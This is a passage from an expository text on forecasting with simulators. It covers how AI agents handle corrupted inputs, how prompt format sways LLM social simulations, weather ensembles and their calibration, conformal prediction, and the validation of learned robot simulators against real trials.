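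The researchers also inspected all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the corrupted one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it never suspected in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. In 13 cases, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Some of the other failures may be unrelated to the corruption, since an agent can solve a task once and fail an identical second attempt.

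Success rates also don't reflect all the effects of corrupted inputs. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73 per cent more tokens on average with corrupted inputs, although the median barely changed. A few very long runs caused the increase, so a forecast that ignored the corruption would have been about right for a typical run but far too low for total token use.

### Simulated societies

Researchers also let many language-model agents interact to study cooperation, the spread of opinions or the effect of a new platform rule. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a difference can grow or shrink as it passes between them. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with four families of models, usually running each condition 30 times.

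In their first simulation, two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other nothing. The prompt gives each player a *persona*, or short character description. This one tells the player to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. GPT-5.2 players cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the persona was in prose and 23.0 per cent when it was a list.

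The versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. For example, the list includes the instruction to stay "strategic and competitive", while the prose describes the player as a strategic participant. But the table also includes this instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97 per cent of the time when given the table, so the instruction alone can't explain the drop.

To find out what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and copy the other player's last move. The table shows the absolute change in cooperation rate, in percentage points, when they replaced the prose persona. The figures for fixed strategies are averages over the four.

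| Model | List, fixed strategies | List, two copies | Table, fixed strategies | Table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect in four of the eight comparisons and damped it in three. In the last, DeepSeek with the table, the difference was too small to tell. Both amplification and damping may occur because players tend to return what they receive. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both sustain themselves, so a small change has a large effect if it moves the pair from one to the other. GPT-5.2 with the table persona behaved very differently against fixed strategies, but two copies that both start by cooperating may never prompt each other to defect.

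Other changes mattered less. Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved it by at most 6.2 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, interaction damped the effects of all these changes to framing and history.

The second simulation is a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on AI regulation. In each of 15 rounds, the active agents see some of their neighbours' posts and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers wrote the personas either as lists or as prose. With GPT-5.2, agents took the same kind of action under both formats in 99.7 per cent of cases, but with prose, a further 5.15 per cent of their responses went to agents with a different opinion.

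The structure of the network changed too. The researchers measured *assortativity*, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with those who share theirs. Prose lowered it by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no clear effect with the other two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agents changed whom they responded to by 7.35 points, more than GPT-5.2's and in the opposite direction, yet the change in assortativity was too small to distinguish from chance.

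These results are closer to the effect of a small error in a simulator's equations than to a butterfly effect. Lorenz thought that a one-time disturbance, such as a butterfly's, leaves long-run averages unchanged, but a persona stays in the prompt for the whole simulation, and the averages over 30 runs changed. This is a more serious problem for a forecaster, because more runs with the same prompt would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

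### Forecasting the social effects of a deployment

A company might want to know whether showing people ten posts instead of five would make them interact more with those who already agree with them. In the simulated network, this change raised assortativity by 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the model. With GPT-5.2, switching between prose and a list had more than a hundred times the effect of the longer feed.

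The comparison can still be useful. If the company uses the same persona format with both feed lengths, the format's influence may largely cancel out, as a friction error can when a simulator compares two pushes. But this happens only if the longer feed has about the same effect under either format. Ye and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their results don't show whether it does. The company would have to repeat the whole comparison with several formats and models, and check whether the difference between the feed lengths keeps the same sign.

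Ye and colleagues propose a procedure in which researchers write down their claim in advance, then vary both details that should make no difference, such as prompt layout, and conditions that might matter in a real population, such as who is connected to whom. A result that changes with the connections may still hold for certain kinds of network, but one that changes with the layout probably depends on how the prompt was written.

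A result that passes all of these tests may still be wrong about people, because the models could share the same mistake. Ye and colleagues did not compare their simulations with human behaviour, and they say that showing a match requires separate evidence. The earlier work they cite mostly checks whether agents behave plausibly, whether outcomes match known social patterns, or whether human judges find the results convincing. These checks are useful for rejecting bad simulations, but they provide much weaker support for a forecast of how people would respond to something new, since a simulation can reproduce a familiar pattern for the wrong reasons. A direct test would require recording the simulation's forecast before a real change to a platform, then comparing it with how people respond.

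## Forecasting with many runs and estimating the effect of an action

One simulated run gives a single outcome but not its probability. To estimate probabilities, forecasters use an *ensemble*, a set of runs with slightly different starting states, parameters or models.

For the box on the shelf, an engineer could draw 50 possible positions consistent with the camera reading and its usual error, and start one run from each. Each run would also get its own friction value from the range for cardboard on such shelves, and some runs might use a second physics engine. If the box falls in 12 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 24 per cent chance of a fall. With so few runs, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

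The draws also have to reflect correlations between errors. A crooked camera misplaces both boxes on the shelf in the same direction, so drawing their position errors independently would overstate the uncertainty about the gap between the boxes.

### Choosing the starting states

Random draws work well for a box, which has few variables. The main physics-based model at ECMWF, the European weather centre, has about a billion variables, and the centre runs only 50 altered forecasts at a time. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), a small random sample can miss the directions in which errors grow. If the runs stay close together, forecasters can't tell whether the weather is unusually predictable or the sample was poor.

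Real errors tend to lie in the directions in which errors grow. Each estimate of the current weather combines new observations with the previous forecast, so errors that grew during that forecast partly survive, while others fade. Suppose a state has 1,000 independent directions and errors grow quickly in only one of them. A random error spread evenly over all of them typically has about 3 per cent of its length in the growing one. If most of the real error lies there, an ensemble started with random errors of the same size will later have a spread about 30 times too small.

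Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay described one remedy, *breeding*, in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC*. A computer runs two forecasts from slightly different states, shrinks the difference between them to its original size, adds it to the next estimate of the weather, and repeats. This is almost how one estimates a Lyapunov exponent from paired runs, but the forecaster uses the direction of the difference rather than its growth rate. Ensembles of two bred forecasts gave better results than much larger ensembles with random perturbations.

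ECMWF instead calculates *singular vectors*, the small changes that grow most over a fixed period, currently 48 hours. Buizza's *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy* describes an early problem with this method. During the northern summer, the fastest-growing changes were mostly in the southern hemisphere, which left too little spread in the north. ECMWF now calculates them separately for each hemisphere outside the tropics and for up to six tropical areas.

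The centre combines singular vectors with repeated estimates of the current weather. It makes 50 of these estimates, each time adding random errors of realistic size to the observations. The estimates would be enough by themselves if they accurately covered every source of uncertainty, but according to ECMWF, experiments show that they aren't yet. The repeated estimates represent errors that have already grown, and the singular vectors represent those likely to dominate from the second day on.

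ECMWF's first ensembles varied only the starting state. Today the centre also varies 27 elements of the model's physics, such as its treatment of clouds and turbulence. The variations extend over 1,000 to 3,000 km and last 3 to 30 days. If they were independent at every grid point and time step, they would largely cancel out.

The choice of perturbations also affects forecasts from AI models. In work cited by Chen and colleagues, researchers ran the AI model Pangu-Weather from starting states perturbed in three ways. Random perturbations that kept wind and pressure in physical balance gave better forecasts than plain noise or ECMWF's perturbations, but all three methods underestimated the uncertainty in the forecasts.

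### Checking whether the spread is right

In a well-calibrated ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose the members have a variance of $\sigma^2$ around the centre of the distribution. The real outcome then has the same variance, and the average of $M$ members has a variance of $\sigma^2/M$, so the average misses the outcome by a typical (root-mean-square) error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{M}}.$$

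If ten simulated boxes typically have a spread of 2 cm, their average position should miss the real one by about 2.1 cm. If it typically misses by 4 cm, the ensemble is *underdispersive*: its members are too close together, and a forecaster who relies on it will be overconfident. An *overdispersive* ensemble has members too far apart. This check needs many forecasts, because a single outcome can be close to the average by luck. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) adds that a constant bias can also distort the comparison. If the simulator always puts the box 3 cm too far along, the error will exceed the spread even when the spread is right.

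A *rank histogram* shows in more detail where real outcomes fall relative to the ensemble members. With nine members in order of size, there are ten places where an outcome can fall: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. Over 1,000 forecasts, a calibrated ensemble should have about 100 outcomes in each place. If 300 outcomes are below every member and 300 are above, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. A flat histogram does not rule out faults, since an ensemble that is too narrow in winter and too wide in summer may look calibrated over the whole year.

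A forecast can also be calibrated but useless, as when someone forecasts the same long-run frequencies every day. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) therefore rewards both calibration and narrowness. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the real outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

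where $\mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For an ensemble, the score equals the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random, with the same member allowed twice. The table gives the scores for three two-member forecasts of where the box will stop.

| Forecast positions | Score if the box stops at 30 cm | Score if it stops at 40 cm |
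|---|---|---|
| 30 cm and 30 cm | 0 | 10 |
| 29 cm and 31 cm | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 26 cm and 34 cm | 2 | 8 |

The narrow forecast gets the best score when it is right and the worst when it is wrong. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

Developers can also train a network directly on this score. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a network trained this way with a diffusion model, which produces each forecast by gradually refining random noise. The diffusion model's ensemble spread was too small for many variables, while the other network's spread was much closer to its error.

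### An AI ensemble in daily use

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one. It had trained the AI model to minimise the CRPS. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares the two ensembles over a year of forecasts. The AI ensemble scored up to 25 per cent better for conditions above the surface, but worse for some variables high in the atmosphere and for wind at weather stations.

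The spread of AIFS ENS was too large for a range of variables above the surface. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it starts from the same altered states as the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF adds singular vectors to those states to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread, but the AI model has smaller errors and may need smaller changes.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found the reverse problem when they compared both ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations between September and November 2025. The measurements fell outside each ensemble's range too often, which produced strongly U-shaped rank histograms. The AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and both scored worse than a simple forecast made from each station's last 50 wind measurements.

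The same AI ensemble can be too wide in one test and too narrow in another because the tests concern different quantities. All 50 members forecast for 30 km grid squares, so they all leave out a hill beside a station, and their spread doesn't account for its effect. This may also explain why ECMWF set out to reduce "excessive" wind spread in its physics-based ensemble, as described in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, even though Kocsis and Baran had found that ensemble too narrow at stations.

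Much of the error at stations was easy to correct. Kocsis and Baran used the previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements to adjust the centre and width of each new forecast. After this correction, both ensembles beat the simple forecast up to day 11, and little difference remained between them. The results cover only one autumn and the first version of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF replaced in May 2026.

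### What stays predictable beyond the horizon

Well beyond the prediction horizon, an ensemble's members are no more alike than randomly chosen states. The ensemble then contains no information about the starting state, but it still shows how often each kind of state occurs.

In the fish model $x' = 4x(1-x)$, errors double at each step on average, so even if we know the starting value to one part in a million, we can't say whether $x$ will be above 0.9 at step 1,000. But for almost every starting value, $x$ is above 0.9 about 20.5 per cent of the time, and that figure is as good a forecast for step 1,000 as for step 1,000,000.

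ECMWF estimates its model's usual behaviour by rerunning forecasts for dates in the past 20 years, with 11 runs for each date. In Kocsis and Baran's study, a simple forecast based on recent measurements was almost perfectly calibrated, although it used no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

Forecasts of this kind depend on the system's statistics staying the same, and they can fail in several ways.

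A system may have more than one regime. For example, the two language-model players can lock into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If half the pairs always cooperate and the other half never do, the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent, but no pair cooperates half the time. A long record of one pair would show only one of the regimes.

Switches between regimes may also be too rare to appear in the data. If a system switches once every ten years on average, a three-year record has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no switch. Simulated runs can also miss rare failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 300 failures in 100,000 real actions.

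Conditions can also shift, either in the outside world or within the forecasting system. The first version of AIFS starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent when the centre tested the model on estimates from an improved system. The new estimates were presumably better, but their statistics differed from those in the training data. Further training on the new estimates removed nearly all of the increase in error.

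### Estimating what an action changes

Suppose someone wants to know whether seeding clouds today will increase a district's rainfall next week. In the simulator, that rainfall has a standard deviation of 10 mm between runs, and seeding raises its average by 1 mm. If we run the simulator once with seeding and once without, the two totals will typically differ by about 14 mm in either direction. If the variation is bell-shaped, the seeded run will be drier about 47 per cent of the time.

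The useful comparison is between two ensembles. With $n$ independent runs in each arm (with and without the action) and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true effect $d$ to be twice its standard error, we need

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{8 \times 100}{1} = 800$$

runs per arm. Even then, the estimate would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, since it is as likely to come out below 1 mm as above it. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent significance test, we would need about 1,570 runs per arm. Halving the effect quadruples these numbers. With 50 runs per arm, the size of ECMWF's ensemble, an effect would have to be 4 mm to equal twice its standard error.

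Pairing the runs can reduce the number. Each run with the action gets the same starting state and the same random numbers as one run without it, a technique called *common random numbers*. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the requirement becomes

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{d^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 lowers the number of pairs needed from 800 to 80, and a correlation of 0.99 lowers it to 8. This works well for a box that slides and stops, because a slippery patch of shelf affects both pushes in much the same way.

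Chaos removes most of this gain. The action makes paired runs diverge, and once they differ as much as two unrelated runs, the correlation is gone and 800 pairs are needed again. Pairing then helps only if the runs share conditions that still affect the outcome. If a third of the variance in rainfall comes from the sea temperature, which both runs share and seeding does not alter, $\rho$ is about 0.33 and about 530 pairs are needed. Measuring the outcome earlier, while the runs are still similar, also keeps the correlation high, but the action may not have had its full effect by then.

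Paired runs can also separate because of how the program assigns random numbers, even without chaos. Many epidemic simulations draw all their random numbers in order from one generator. Suppose a vaccinated person avoids infection, so the program skips the draw that would have set how long the illness lasts. Every later event then gets a number that belonged to a different event in the paired run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) removes this source of noise by keeping the random numbers aligned between runs, so that any remaining separation comes from the simulated system. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) keeps them aligned by tying each number to the identity of an event, such as one person's contact with another at a given time.

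Numerical noise alone can make two runs of a weather simulator diverge. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018), in *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments*, studied simulations that test whether a local change, such as irrigation, alters the weather far away. The change created tiny numerical noise that crossed the simulated region faster than any physical influence could. In areas with rain clouds, chaos amplified the noise into substantial differences between runs, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of the local change.

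Comparing ensembles run with and without an action shows how the action changes the distribution of outcomes, but not what it would do in an individual case. For example, if cloud seeding made some dry weeks wet and an equal number of wet weeks dry, the two ensembles could look identical. Extra runs also cannot correct a simulator that responds too weakly to small changes, as some AI weather models do.

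### Conformal prediction

An engineer who doesn't trust an ensemble's spread can build an interval from past errors instead. Suppose the engineer has compared forecasts with real outcomes for 99 pushes that weren't used to build the forecasting method, and the 90th smallest error is 1.8 cm. The forecast for the next push, plus or minus 1.8 cm, is then a 90 per cent interval.

This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, which Shafer and Vovk explain in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007). The new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks by size, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the engineer uses the error whose rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The reasoning does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the simulator to be accurate, but a poor simulator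 gives wide intervals.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the data, including the new case, is equally probable. Separate pushes under unchanged conditions satisfy this, but successive moments of a single push do not, because each depends on the one before. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. If one box in ten is heavy, an interval that fails for every heavy box and no others still covers 90 per cent of pushes.

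When conditions drift slowly, recent errors predict future errors better than old ones do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives recent errors more weight when setting prediction intervals, which limits how much coverage the intervals lose as conditions change.

An AI system's own actions can also break exchangeability. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network and reroutes traffic accordingly. The rerouting changes the congestion, so the prediction no longer holds. Similarly, if the robot uses its intervals to decide that it can safely push boxes closer to the edge, it will soon be making pushes unlike the 99 in its record.

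If the system's choices change only which situations arise, and not how each situation turns out, the engineer can reweight the past errors to match the new mix of situations. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) derives such weights for AI agents that choose their own next data. But reweighting works only if some past cases resemble the new ones.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study a harder case, in which using a predictor also changes outcomes. In their example, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by $\lambda$. If $B$ is the highest density of scores (the share of applicants per unit of score), then moving the cutoff by a distance $c$ changes the probability of any event by at most $Lc$, where $L = \lambda B$. With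 $L = 0.3$ and a shift of 0.05, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 88.5 per cent at worst.

A bank that keeps updating its predictor may eventually reach a stable point, where the predictor suits the behaviour it causes. Mahrous and Di Pietro find that the amount of data needed for valid predictions at that point grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, so the bank needs about 4 times the usual amount when $L$ is 0.5 and 100 times when $L$ is 0.9.

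When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every system of that sensitivity unless it predicts that anything may happen. The proof compares two systems, one where an event is always slightly more likely than predicted and one where it is always slightly less likely. No method can reliably distinguish them from a limited sample, but repeated updating makes the event almost certain in the first system and almost impossible in the second. This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with a high $L$ may still be easy to predict.

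### Errors that all members share

An ensemble represents only the uncertainty that someone built into it. If all 50 simulated shelves have half the real friction, the boxes might stop within 1 cm of one another but all 5 cm too far along. Running 5,000 simulations would give the same wrong answer. As with domain randomization, varying the friction helps if the range includes the true value, but not if the simulator lacks the effect that matters. The hawkmoth dispute is about how often such structural errors ruin a forecast's probabilities.

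A storm in April 2025 brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles both gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the highest totals. A likely factor is that neither ensemble's grid is fine enough to represent the mountains in detail. Changing the starting state would not correct that.

The CRPS shows how much a forecaster can gain by combining different models. Suppose a forecaster mixes two forecasts, $F_1$ with weight $w$ and $F_2$ with weight $1-w$. Expanding the square in the CRPS gives

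$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{blend}} = w\,\text{CRPS}_1 + (1-w)\,\text{CRPS}_2 - w(1-w)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(F_1 - F_2)^2\,dz.$$

The last term is the benefit of disagreement, which is zero if the two forecasts are identical. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, tested this on British temperatures in the winter of 2024–25, giving the better model a weight of 80 per cent. Blending the Met Office's regional ensemble with ECMWF's AI ensemble gave better forecasts than either alone, at every range up to five days. A blend of ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles was less accurate than a blend of either with the Met Office's, because the two ECMWF ensembles were too similar. They may be similar because the AI model learned from ECMWF's estimates of past weather and starts from the same estimate of current weather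 as the physics-based model.

Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence when they rely on the same data or assumptions. Past outcomes can reveal an error that all the members share, as with the corrections at weather stations, but only if the error recurs. A new policy has no past outcomes until someone tries it on the real system.

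## Checking a simulator against real trials

Real trials of a new policy are slow and can cause damage, so engineers often run only a few dozen and rely on simulation for the rest. They can also use those few trials to check how far to trust the simulator. In a *paired trial*, engineers run the policy from the same starting situation in reality and in simulation, then compare the outcomes. The simulated run is called the real trial's *twin*. For example, if a real box starts 20 cm from the end of a shelf, turned by ten degrees, the simulated box starts in the same position.

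How closely a simulated trial has to match its real twin depends on what the simulator is for. An engineer designing a gripper may need the simulated box to follow the real box's path. A manager forecasting next month's damage needs the right success rate, even if the simulator is wrong about which pushes fail. A developer choosing between two policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, and someone deciding where the robot may work needs to know the conditions under which the robot starts to fail.

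### Measuring agreement across policies

Researchers who compare several policies usually report the *Pearson correlation* between real and simulated success rates. If policy $i$ succeeds at a rate $R_i$ in reality and $S_i$ in simulation, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages over all the policies, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

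The correlation is 1 if the points lie on any rising straight line and −1 if they lie on any falling one. A simulator that halves every success rate therefore still has a correlation of 1, even though the line isn't $S = R$.

*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures the cost of ranking mistakes. The simulator makes such a mistake when it gives the worse of two policies the higher score, and the cost is the difference between their real success rates. For each of the $K$ policies, we take the costliest mistake that involves it, then average:

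$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\{(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\}.$$

The table shows three invented cases with three policies each. Success rates are in per cent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Real rates | Simulated rates | Correlation | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 60, 30 | 45, 30, 15 | 1.00 | 0 | 30 |
| 71, 70, 69 | 69, 70, 71 | −1.00 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
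| 90, 60, 55 | 85, 55, 62 | 0.94 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

In the first case, the simulator ranks the policies perfectly but gets every success rate wrong by half. In the second, the correlation is the worst possible, yet every rate is within two points of the true value, and choosing the wrong policy would barely lower the success rate. In the third, the correlation is high although the simulator swaps the second and third policies. The correlation depends heavily on how much the policies differ, since almost any simulator will rank a policy that nearly always succeeds above one that nearly always fails.

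### High correlations over eight policies

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) compared a learned video simulator with RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks robot policies using real trials. Each simulated run started from the first camera images of a RoboArena episode, and the policy then acted on generated video for 30 seconds. A language model scored each video from 0 to 5. The eight policies' average scores, from 4,186 runs in total, had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

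A video earns 3 or 4 points if the simulation breaks down as the robot touches or handles the right object, for example because the object vanishes. This avoids penalizing the policy for the simulator's faults and probably makes the ranking more accurate, but the score therefore doesn't predict how often a policy will finish its task. The table shows how the correlation changes with the type of score and the language model that assigns it.

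| Type of score | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| Success rate | 0.901 | 0.876 |

All four correlations are high, but each is calculated from only eight policies. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.901 runs from about 0.54 to 0.98. More simulated runs would make each policy's score more precise, but only testing more policies would show whether the correlation holds for new ones.

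Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The researchers suggest that developers could use the simulator to evaluate policies for places where real tests are impractical. However, the leaderboard contains no trials in spacecraft or mines. A simulator whose results did not depend on the surroundings would also preserve the ranking, so the result is weak evidence about how the policies would perform in those places.

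*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 for another video simulator, also over eight policies. The comparison was with LIBERO, a physics-based simulator, so the result shows how well one simulator predicts another. The policies were versions of a single robot model, with success rates in LIBERO from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. The researchers ran each policy from the same 300 starting states in both simulators. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. If a policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its success rates in two independent sets of 300 trials would differ by about 3 points on average, so chance alone could explain differences of this size.

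A second video simulator in the same test had a correlation of 0.91 but was much less useful for choosing a policy. The three best policies had real LIBERO scores of 79.0, 82.0 and 85.0 per cent, but the simulator estimated them at 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent, which ranked the best policy last of the three.

Davies and colleagues also trained a policy entirely inside PrimeSim. This is a harder test than scoring fixed policies, because training can exploit a simulator's flaws. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent, and PrimeSim's estimates were 60.1 per cent before training and 71.9 per cent after. The training was short, so a longer run might still have led the policy to exploit a flaw.

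### Where and why policies fail

Developers can't tell from a success rate what to fix. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce the way policies fail. Their main reference was RoboTwin, a physics-based simulator of two-armed robots, in which they ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks. They also repeated the reference runs from the same starting scenes to measure how much the results vary by chance.

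The learned simulators did much worse here than in the two previous studies, even on success rates. Their correlations with the reference ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while the repeated reference runs reached 0.94. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task and then averaged over tasks. Jeon and colleagues instead compared overall scores, so overestimating a policy on one task could cancel out underestimating it on another. The simulators and policies also differed. Correlations within tasks are more useful for finding out which policy is best at a particular task, such as stacking blocks.

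Human experts sorted the failures into two kinds. In a planning failure, the robot attempts the wrong action, such as picking up the basket instead of the cloth. An execution failure happens during the right action, such as when the robot drops the cloth. The simulated rates of each kind were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between repeated reference runs.

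The simulators were no better at showing which step of a task went wrong. In one task, the robot had to put three blocks in order of size. Using the FastWAM policy, 66 per cent of the reference runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the small block, and 16 per cent failed when it tried to put the block down. In the learned simulator DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. The total failure rates were fairly close, at 88 per cent in the reference runs and 76 per cent in DreamDojo, but a developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing the block instead of grasping it.

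The last test concerned the boundary between success and failure. The researchers changed one feature of a scene, such as an object's position, angle or size, in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring settings whose reference success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and ran each learned simulator ten times at both settings.

In the clearest example, a robot had to adjust a bottle. When the researchers turned the bottle from −60 to −80 degrees, the reference success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven learned simulators predicted an increase in success, one no change, and two a drop of only 20 points. The predicted change was too small in 400 of the 420 comparisons (60 pairs for each of the seven simulators). For changes of position, even the best simulators identified the less reliable setting only 68.5 per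 cent of the time.

Part of this result comes from the choice of pairs. Every pair has a large change in the reference, so a simulator with purely random errors would also tend to predict smaller changes. The test also can't measure how often the simulators predict a boundary where none exists, and ten runs give only a rough success rate at each setting. But chance doesn't explain the bottle example, and the pattern fits the other evidence that learned simulators respond too weakly to small changes and predict successful grasps that wouldn't happen. Zhang and colleagues also compared failures with those of a real humanoid robot, but they tested boundaries only against physics-based simulators.

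### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, engineers can measure the error in a few paired trials and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots in a method called SureSim. The method builds on *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

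Suppose an engineer runs $n$ real trials with outcomes $Y_i$ (1 for success and 0 for failure), whose twins have outcomes $f_i$. The engineer also simulates $N$ further situations, with outcomes $f_j$. The estimated real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate, and the second corrects it. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60 per cent of 50 real trials, in 70 per cent of simulations of the same 50 situations, and in 72 per cent of 1,000 further simulations. The simulator overestimated the success rate in those 50 situations by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62 per cent. This is slightly higher than the 60 per cent from real trials because the 50 situations seem to have been a little harder than average.

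To find out how much precision this adds, we need to know how often twins disagree. The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069.$$

If twins disagree 20 per cent of the time, the difference $Y_i - f_i$ is 1 or −1 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest. Its average is −0.1, so its variance is $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$. The standard error of the combined estimate is then

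$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{50}+\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.063.$$

An engineer would need about 60 real trials to reach that precision without the simulator, so the simulations save about ten trials, or 17 per cent. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand would lower the standard error only to 0.062, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired trials.

The savings in the experiments were similar. Badithela and colleagues used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score was 0.160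 wide, compared with 0.187 from real trials alone. This reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent. For a second, more general policy, the reduction was just over 20 per cent.

A calculation like the one above would predict a saving of about 40 per cent for the tomato policy. SureSim probably achieves less because its intervals are valid for any number of trials and assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1. This caution may be worthwhile with so few trials. When the researchers tested a method without this guarantee, its intervals became less likely to contain the true average as they added simulations.

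The guarantee depends on the real and simulated situations being random draws from the same population. In the experiments, the extra simulations used objects from a different collection of 3D models. The second policy scored 0.820 on average with the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 with the extra ones. Its average real score was 0.825, so the formula gives an estimate of about 0.78. This lower estimate is right if the 120 real objects happened to be easy to grasp, but wrong if the extra models are harder to grasp than real objects. The paired trials can't show which is true, because nobody tested the extra objects in reality.

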